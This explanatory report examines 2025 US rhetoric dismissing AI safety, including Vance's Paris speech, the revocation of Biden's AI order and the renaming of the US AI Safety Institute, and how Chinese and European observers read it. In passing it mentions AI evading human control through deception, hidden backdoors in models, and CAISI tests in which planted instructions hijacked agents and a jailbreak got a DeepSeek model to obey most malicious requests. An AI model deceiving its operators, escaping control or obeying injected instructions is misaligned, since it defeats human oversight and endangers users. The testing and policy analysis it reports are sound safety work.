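# US official rhetoric dismissing AI safety in 2025 and how rivals read it

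## Why does it matter how rivals read American talk about AI risk?

In 2025 the United States government signaled publicly three times that it ranked leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) above AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", according to the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), the government's testing body for advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 23 July the White House released a national AI plan called "Winning the Race".

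A signal is any word or act from which an observer infers what another actor intends. Did these three lead foreign observers, especially the Chinese, to believe that America is reckless with AI, and was that belief correct? If China's leaders thought Washington would accept a high risk of disaster to come first, they might see little point in holding back for safety or negotiating limits. If they were wrong about Washington, both countries could end up taking a risk that neither government wanted.

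Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind chatbots. Catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a model to help design a pathogen, or through loss of human control, when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Officials can use it whatever they think about catastrophe risk, since a government may consider a race dangerous and still intend to win it.

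### The American position before 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the American government talked openly about the risk of catastrophe from AI. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order opens by crediting AI with "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and much of it concerns familiar harms such as fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. It also covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger national security or public health. The order gives three examples: the model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, power offensive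 cyber operations, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of such models. Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected their model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, including any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons and of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Until Commerce set other thresholds, these duties covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not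 require developers to get permission before training a model. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities across the whole order.

Within days, Vice President Kamala Harris took the same message abroad. Speaking at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, she warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions" and of threats to "the very existence of humanity", according to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023). She wanted present dangers addressed as well as extreme ones. A White House background note, preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023), lists among the speech's aims a definition of AI safety that runs from "potentially catastrophic risks" to bias and disinformation.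 Because the definition was so broad, an American politician could later come to dislike "AI safety" for reasons that had nothing to do with bioweapons.

Harris was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through intentional misuse or problems of control. It lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The declaration is not binding and leaves each country to regulate as it sees fit. Still, it gave Beijing and Washington a common text on catastrophic risk, with which anyone could compare American statements in 2025.

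The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) dates from the same week. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for testing them. The institute would also work with sister institutes abroad, beginning with Britain's. The department reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for a global network of such institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. A year after Biden's order, the department said a consortium on AI safety had about 280 members.

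The Biden administration also wanted the United States to lead in AI. Its order says that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". But it adds that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and it promises to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The next administration's orders kept the goal of leading but left out the offer to competitors.

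### The reversal of January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancels 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda in a single list, with the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules and another on sanctions over the West Bank. Its opening section attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI. A foreign analyst reading the document for Trump's views on dangerous AI could have learned only that he was undoing Biden's work.

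Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI, followed on 23 January. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and gives national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the reasons. The order gave senior officials 180 days to write an action plan, which was released in July. It also required them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it. Work that did not obstruct "dominance" could in principle survive the review, and the US AISI kept its name for another four months.

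Official language about AI changed more completely than the institutions behind it. Executive Order 14179 does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and "safe" occurs only in the title of the order that Trump had revoked. The only fault in AI systems that it warns against is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, calls the order a "fundamental reorientation" away from risk management, which seems an accurate description of the text's priorities. However, failing to mention catastrophe is weaker evidence of dismissing the risk than denying it would be. When Trump returned to the subject in December 2025, he complained about damage to business. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

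### What "dismissing AI safety" can mean

"Risk dismissal" can refer to any official statement that plays down AI danger, but these statements can make quite different claims. Suppose an official says, "Licensing rules would slow our laboratories and protect nobody." A listener may infer that the official rejects such rules because they would do more harm than good, but can infer very little about how dangerous the official thinks AI is. Someone who expects terrible things from AI could say the same, because they think a licensing office would not prevent them, or that voluntary testing and tight security would work better. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic American commentary, took the Paris speech as a statement about regulation, calling it a "full-throated rejection" of the European approach.

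Suppose instead that the official says, "We are closing the safety office, because 'safety' has become a polite word for censorship." The official is rejecting the institutions that use the word "safety" and what the word has come to mean in domestic politics. Tests for bioweapons might continue under another name, or they might stop, and a listener can't tell which from this sentence. American commentators reading the same announcement in their own language disagreed on this point after the June renaming. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk mitigation and towards speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

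A third official says, "No AI system will ever kill people in large numbers or slip out of its operators' control." This official is denying that catastrophe is possible, and only this sentence of the three expresses a belief about the danger itself. If the official means it, a listener can expect the official to see no reason to spend money or time preventing catastrophe. It is also a far stronger claim than the other two, and an official can oppose every AI regulation ever proposed without claiming anything close to it.

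Real statements can mix different kinds of dismissal. In Paris, Vance set aside the word "safety" in his opening and made "excessive regulation" one of his main targets, but he also said this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). Someone who heard only the opening could come away with a different impression of him than someone who heard the whole speech. The January orders are easier to classify. Executive Order 14179 rejects regulation, and neither it nor the mass revocation denies that catastrophe is possible.

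### Recklessness as something a rival infers

Recklessness means willingness to accept a high chance of catastrophe in order to be first. Rivals cannot observe this trait in the people who decide for a government. They have to guess from speeches, budgets, laws and laboratories how likely American leaders think a catastrophe is and how much risk those leaders would accept to win.

By this definition, an official who sincerely denies that catastrophe is possible is not reckless, but is mistaken if the danger is real. Mistaken and reckless governments might look alike to Beijing for some time, since both would press ahead without precautions. They would act differently after a frightening accident or a convincing experiment, because new evidence can change the course of a government that was wrong about the danger, while a reckless one had already taken the danger into account and gone ahead.

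So none of the three invented sentences expresses recklessness. A sentence that did would be more like "It could go terribly wrong, and we are going ahead because coming second would be worse," which is closer to an alarm than to a dismissal. A rival who infers American recklessness from American dismissals therefore has to add an assumption that the dismissals don't state, for instance that the officials privately know how dangerous AI is and talk it down because they intend to run the risk anyway. That assumption may be true.

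### Whose reading is at issue

The main reader is the Chinese government rather than China as a whole, because the government's beliefs bear most directly on what China does. Those beliefs are hard to determine because Chinese officials, like American ones, choose their public statements for effect. The government's signing of the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 shows only that it was willing to endorse a text about catastrophic harm.

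Chinese scholars who study American policy at universities and research institutes write in more detail. Some may influence officials, but their articles are not government positions, and those in English are written partly for foreigners. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), an English-language article reposted by a Tsinghua University research centre, shows how much a specialist's reading can differ from what an American might expect. Xiao sees a shift to "permissionless innovation", which puts technical progress ahead of precaution, and attributes much of it to the influence of conservative technology investors. But the article begins by stressing continuity with Biden, who it says also aimed to keep America's technological lead and win the global competition. Xiao treats the July plan as deregulation combined with industrial policy. He notes the rejection of regulation but does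 not mention catastrophe or explicitly conclude that American policy is reckless.

The Chinese public hears about American AI policy mostly through news coverage, if at all, and opinion polls may reflect people's feelings about the United States in general more than their views on its AI policy. A poll that found widespread distrust would be weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership believes.

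European and other governments had their own reasons to object to what Vance said. Many are American allies and customers, and the European Union had just passed an AI Act of the kind he was criticising, so a European complaint about the speech may have more to do with trade, sovereignty or manners than with catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes a "widening three-way rift" between the United States, Europe and China. But the sides were less distinct than that phrase suggests. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), European leaders at the same summit made clear that their main concern was now competition rather than safety. Leaders who had just made that change themselves had little basis for treating Vance's similar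 position as proof that the United States would risk catastrophe.

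## What did Vance say about AI safety in Paris, and how did Europe take it?

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. JD Vance, three weeks into his vice presidency, gave his first major policy speech in office there, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

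### The speech

Vance opened his speech by contrasting "AI safety" with "AI opportunity" and noting that an earlier summit had "safety" in its title (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, full transcript). He said that meetings like this one tended to be "too risk averse", and that he had never encountered a technology that so clearly called for the opposite attitude. He was rejecting the word "safety" and the agenda Britain had set for the first summit, but he did not comment on how dangerous AI is.

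He then announced four priorities. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and America the "partner of choice" for other countries. Governments should not kill a young industry with "excessive regulation". AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and American AI policy would favour workers. Only the warning about regulation is plainly a dismissal of risk, and in it Vance rejected rules without addressing the danger. With the promise to workers he made the flattest denial in the speech, that AI "will never replace human beings". He was talking about jobs, though out of context the line sounds like a claim about human survival. In the next sentence he complained about AI executives who dwell on the "fear of replacing workers".

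Vance spent about a minute and a half of the speech on European rules. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He named the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms police content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but not the EU's AI Act. His complaints were about compliance costs and what he saw as censorship, and had little to do with rules meant to prevent a disaster.

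Vance made his harshest remark about safety in a passage about electricity. After complaining that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Vance was framing AI as a race and mocking people who worry about safety, though calling their worry useless does not necessarily mean he thought it groundless. Soon afterwards he said he distrusted calls for safety rules because they often come from companies that already dominate the market, and that politicians should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or "the incumbent". This argument against regulation is reasonable as far as it goes, although a rule can benefit both.

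Vance spoke of danger more openly when he turned to "authoritarian regimes". He did not name China, but his examples of surveillance cameras and 5G equipment pointed to it. He said that such regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to stop adversaries from gaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He warned other governments that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". These warnings suggest that he thought AI could be dangerous, but the precaution he proposed was to protect American models and chips from theft and misuse, and he said nothing about testing the American models.

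Vance ended by describing a sword he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. It had made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. He said that if governments held back from things "that could be conceived of as dangerous, things like AI", they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He allowed that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window", but immediately added that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

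### Did Vance deny that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Vance conceded in the speech that some concerns about safety are legitimate and would remain despite the change of subject, but he did not identify them or promise that anyone in the government would work on them. He used the word "safety" five times without explaining what it covered. He did not mention loss of control, engineered pathogens or any other way AI might cause mass harm, although Kamala Harris had warned of AI-made bioweapons as vice president fifteen months earlier. CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) noted that safety "wasn't completely ignored", but inferred how he ranked it from another remark, in which he distinguished between protecting children from online predators and policing what adults may read.

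Vance conceded more by comparing AI to a sword than he did in his qualifier. Weapons are dangerous by design, and he put AI beside them, though only as something that people might see as dangerous. Because a sword does nothing until someone picks it up, the comparison allows for misuse but leaves out the possibility of a system acting against its own operators, which was part of what worried the countries at Bletchley.

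Vance came closest to recklessness in this closing passage, where he allowed that there might be danger but argued that holding back would be worse. He never suggested that the chance of disaster was high, or that America should go ahead even if it were. A hostile listener could read those claims into the speech, and could also quote his remark that overregulation deters innovators from "taking the risks necessary to advance the ball", though in context those sound like business risks.

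### Whom he was addressing

European regulators were the most obvious audience. Vance asked "our European friends, in particular" to meet AI with optimism, and the threat in the passage on American companies was aimed at officials who enforce EU law. He also had American listeners in mind, and part of the speech had more to do with domestic politics than with the summit. He promised "big tech, little tech" a level playing field, tied AI to higher wages and to the administration's immigration policy, and made fun of image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man.

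A third group consisted of governments choosing between American and Chinese technology. Vance warned them about cheap, subsidised equipment and repeated the Silicon Valley saying "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". A month earlier, the Chinese startup DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had dropped by 17 per cent (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). According to the Associated Press analysis *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), his message to foreign partners was that there was room for them on the "Trump train", but that America was willing to leave them behind.

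Vance could reach any of these listeners without saying how likely he thought a catastrophe was, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believes. The speech discussed the Chinese government but was mainly addressed to others.

### The summit statement

The hosts also asked governments to sign a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, and the United States and Britain refused. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and all 27 EU members, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press counts differ, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Some of the confusion arose because the French presidency removed Montenegro and a second mention of Sweden from the list, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Hong Kong's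 The Standard.

The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but also open, inclusive, ethical and "sustainable for people and the planet". They praised the earlier summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety, and promised to keep addressing the risks that AI poses to "information integrity". The Bletchley text had warned of "catastrophic" harm, but the Paris text contains no such warning. A government could sign or refuse to sign it without taking a position on whether AI might kill people, so the American refusal is poor evidence of the US view of catastrophic risk. China's signature, which surprised some observers, is also poor evidence of its view, since the statement contains no rule that a Chinese developer could break. The European signatures were not a reply to Vance. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure*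 (2025), the member states had approved the EU's endorsement on 6 February, five days before he spoke.

Washington gave no reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. Journalists looked for reasons in the speech, as Hallam did, or in what they heard from others. A Press Association report, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), mentions reports that the Americans disliked wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, notes wide speculation that language on diversity and inclusivity was partly to blame. If so, the objection came from the American culture war rather than from a view about dangerous AI. The administration may also not have been ready to sign. Amit Elazari, who runs a policy intelligence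 company and attended the summit, told CyberScoop that hesitation was unsurprising in an administration still working out its own policy.

The British government did explain why it had not signed the summit statement. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions" about national security. He insisted that "This isn't about the US," LBC reported. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords with the same explanation and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

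Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not persuaded. He told the BBC that it was hard to find what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A popular theory was that Britain wanted to please the US and avoid tariffs. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls that explanation "undeniably convenient" and examines domestic causes instead. The two governments had little in common here beyond their refusal, since Britain objected that the text was too weak on security, which is close to the opposite of dismissing risk.

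### The argument over changing the subject

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". As AFP paraphrased him in The Standard, governments could have used it to ensure that democracies control AI, prepare for safety threats from the technology, and get ahead of the social and economic disruption. His criticism was of the whole summit, not just Vance. He and Vance more or less agree that democracies should control AI. They differ on whether governments should also prepare together now for harm from AI systems themselves, which Vance did not ask anyone to do.

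Vance's warning about incumbents applies to Amodei, whose company might gain from rules that smaller competitors could not afford. This is a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully, but it does not refute it. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute that sells no AI products, told CyberScoop that neither government nor companies needed to give up safety or security to compete. He was speaking mainly about elections, and pointed out that other industries operate under basic rules like the ones he wanted.

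The R Street Institute was sympathetic to the speech and read it as a rejection of European regulation. It thought the earlier summits had been a mistake, because they were gloomy and interest groups used them to try to slow or even pause AI, and that Vance was right to want no part of that. It also thought he was offering Europe a way to become a leader in technology again, if it would stop punishing American companies. Its main argument was that if democracies burden their companies with cautious rules, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and the world will get AI made for repression.

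That argument is strong if the rules would slow companies a great deal and prevent little harm. It is much weaker if an American laboratory could cause the disaster itself, a possibility that Amodei's case depends on and R Street does not address. Neither the speech nor the arguments around it in Paris did much to settle how likely that is.

### What Macron and von der Leyen replied

Macron had started to move in Vance's direction before Vance spoke. On 10 February, in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) told investors and entrepreneurs that Europe had to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". He celebrated 109 billion euros of investment in France. He also poked fun at a "good friend" across the ocean who says "drill, baby, drill", saying France could offer "plug, baby, plug" because of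 its nuclear power stations.

The next day Macron defended rules, largely as a way to get people to use AI. Speaking after Vance, he said rules were part of "the foundation" that would let AI "arrive and endure", along with innovation and acceleration. AFP, in The Standard, described this as an apparent rebuff. According to Hallam, Vance had already left when Macron gave the closing address. In it Macron again said he favoured cutting red tape, but argued that without regulation people would not trust AI and might reject it.

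Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also spoke after Vance. In her prepared text (von der Leyen, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*), she said that AI "has to be safe", that the AI Act existed to give 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27, and that safety was "in the interest of business". She then promised to cut red tape, which matched Vance's message so closely that Fortune's headline for the report by Adamson and Madhani puts her words directly after his.

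Von der Leyen also described AI as a race. She said it was "far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs", but that Europe should compete in its own way, with open-source models and applications in industry. She hoped to mobilise 200 billion euros for this. She defended the AI Act to an audience that had just heard Vance attack European regulation, but she did not contradict him on the need for speed. Bortoletto (2025), reporting for the European news site Eunews, wrote that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington", which slightly overstates their agreement.

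### Britain drops the word "safety"

On 14 February, three days after the speech, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also get a team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

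The announcement said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", a line that could have been written with Washington in mind, since these subjects had led Vance to distrust official talk about AI harms. However, neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter of 24 February to the chair of a House of Commons committee mentions the United States, and three days is very little time to rename an institute in response to a speech. Ministers may have been reacting to the change of mood in Washington since January. In his letter, Kyle said the change to the institute brought it into line with what the public expected of it.

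The same letter has a stronger warning about catastrophe than anything in Vance's speech. Kyle (2025) cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks and that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them". The British government had dropped the word "safety" but still talked about both misuse and loss of control, which is a reason to be cautious about judging the American renaming by the name alone.

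### Did American pressure change European policy?

The first test case was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people sue over damage caused by AI. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission announced the withdrawal in a work programme adopted on 11 February, the day of the speech. Datta and Hartmann (2025) linked the withdrawal to the speech in their headline, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. They reported that the Commission had added the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of the programme, which would fit a late political decision.

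EU officials gave other explanations. The programme cites "no foreseeable agreement". *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the EU denied acting under American pressure, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times the aim was to become more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. On 18 February another Commission official, Ioana Mazilescu, told members of the European Parliament that the main cause was the difficulty of the legislative file (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). In April, Virkkunen told another parliamentary committee that the directive would not have produced uniform rules across the EU (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*).

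These denials are limited evidence, because officials who had given way to Washington would probably not have admitted it. But *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal analysis published by Verfassungsblog, seems fair in concluding that American opposition may have influenced the decision, though the proposal was in trouble before the summit. The directive dealt with lawsuits after harm had occurred, so its loss might matter a lot to an injured customer but much less to preventing a catastrophe.

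In March, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken some of its rules under lobbying from American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. The Commission was then preparing a code of practice on how the largest AI companies should comply with the act.

In November, Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the Commission was proposing to pause parts of the law and that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to it. Fortune (2025) attributes the claim about "engaging" to an unnamed senior EU official. This is much closer to an official acknowledging American influence than the February statements were. But engaging with the administration doesn't necessarily mean obeying it. Meta and Alphabet had also been asking for changes for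 months, and the Commission had its own "simplification agenda".

### What did Europeans infer about America?

Europeans had good reason to see commercial interest in the speech. Vance had defended American companies by threatening to resist foreign rules, and had invited other countries to buy American. Macron and von der Leyen also spoke largely in commercial terms. They cited investment figures and promised simpler rules, and Macron had urged European companies to buy European the evening before Vance spoke.

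Europeans could also see an ideological break. Vance had described European content rules as censorship, and the speculation about diversity language in the summit statement is consistent with a dispute over values. CyberScoop expected some EU countries to follow the US to keep up with China and others to act as a counterweight.

There is far less evidence that European leaders took Vance's speech as a sign of American recklessness. Von der Leyen did not accuse Washington of risking a catastrophe in her speech, and neither did Macron in the remarks that news agencies reported. The RUSI commentary is more critical. It describes an AI safety community that came to Paris expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley, whatever else they emphasised, and was disappointed with the summit as well as with Vance. Perhaps the most alarming comment came from Pierre Vandier, a French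 admiral who oversees modernisation at NATO. He told the Associated Press (Adamson and Madhani) that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything", though he did not say that the Americans would be the ones to lose it.

European leaders may have worried more in private than they showed in public. They depended on the United States for their defence and were trying to attract investment, some of it American, so they had reasons to keep any darker suspicions to themselves.

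## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute on 3 June 2025, less than four months after Vance's speech. British ministers had also dropped "safety" from their institute's name but insisted that its work would stay the same. Lutnick promised to reform the American institute as well as rename it, so judging what changed requires comparing what its staff did before and after.

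### The institute under Biden

The institute could not order a company to do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to collaborate with it on safety evaluations of their major models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, but no law obliged them to act on the results. Biden had separately required developers to submit reports, under an executive order that Trump revoked in January.

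The institute's staff also wrote guidance, including a draft that NIST published to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said in March 2024 that the institute would focus on reducing such risks and on watermarking, which means marking AI-made content so that people can identify it. It worked with the foreign sister institutes that Raimondo wanted to join into a network. According to Nextgov, it also talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies, so American commercial interests were part of its work before Trump returned to office.

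### What Lutnick announced

Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave no example. It is hard to see how this applied to the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He may have meant Biden's AI policy in general, or shared Vance's suspicion that officials use talk of harm as a way to police opinion. Although he accused his predecessors of using national security as a pretext, he kept it as the reason for testing, promising in the same statement that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards".

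In its full statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. It directed the renamed centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biosecurity includes engineered pathogens, so the centre remained responsible for at least some catastrophic risks.

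The department did not define "demonstrable". Presumably it meant dangers that testers can show in an experiment, for example by checking whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, rather than dangers that someone has only argued for. Biden's order had given evasion of human control as one of its three examples of serious danger. Lutnick's department left it out, though the words "such as" meant that its list was not exhaustive. The closest it came was to ask for a search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems only, a backdoor being a hidden way to make a system misbehave on cue. If an American model deceived its own developers, the centre could have studied it under the general heading of threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but it had no instruction to look for such deception.

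The centre's new duties also reflected Vance's complaints about Europe. It was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Biden had set up the institute partly to agree on tests with other countries, but it now had orders to oppose some of those countries' regulations.

| Function | Before June 2025 | In the June 2025 announcement |
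|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept: voluntary agreements and unclassified tests for national security risks |
| Guidance for developers | Draft guidance on evaluating and reducing risks | Kept, with security as the aim and voluntary standards |
| Watermarking | One of Kelly's priorities | Absent |
| Loss of human control | One of the dangers in Biden's order | Absent |
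| Foreign models | Not among Kelly's stated priorities | Added: capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with sister institutes and allied governments | Changed: resisting foreign regulation, American dominance of standards |
| Link to industry | A consortium of about 280 members | Added: industry's main point of contact in government for testing |

Staff may have continued work that a press release did not mention. A week later, in slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) described the change in three bullet points about testing, industry and where the centre would sit. The agency left out the lines about censorship and dominance.

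### Money, staff and directors

Budgets and appointments are better evidence of how much a government cares about testing than a name, which is easy to change. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026 in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put the year's total closer to $15 million by counting half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons put British spending at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

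Neither report describes a cut from Biden-era funding, so the budget is better evidence of how little Washington spends on testing than of anything Lutnick did in June 2025. Congress has done little to help. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but Transformer gave it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

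The centre kept respected specialists. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, a year after Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The Associated Press also reported departures, without saying how many.

The centre's directors have not lasted. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. Transformer reported that the White House removed him, in part because it disliked Anthropic, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. His replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months.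 A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it still had not, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was also running the centre.

A government can neglect an office without deciding that its subject doesn't matter. But the Burns affair suggests that someone in the administration cared more about a candidate's former employer than about having an expert in charge.

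### Tests of Chinese models

The centre's most visible new work has been testing Chinese AI, a task that Trump's July 2025 plan reinforced. Its first large evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber work, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

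The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Testers tried to hijack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, by planting malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

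These are useful measurements, and some of them concern real dangers. Lutnick used them as advertising, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* picked out the label "adversary AI". Even if the tests were sound, a Chinese reader had good reason to suspect that the American government was now using safety tests to sell American products.

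The centre explained its methods in more detail in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used problems that DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen in training. To combine the results, the staff borrowed a method from school testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's estimated chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The staff then scaled abilities so that every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

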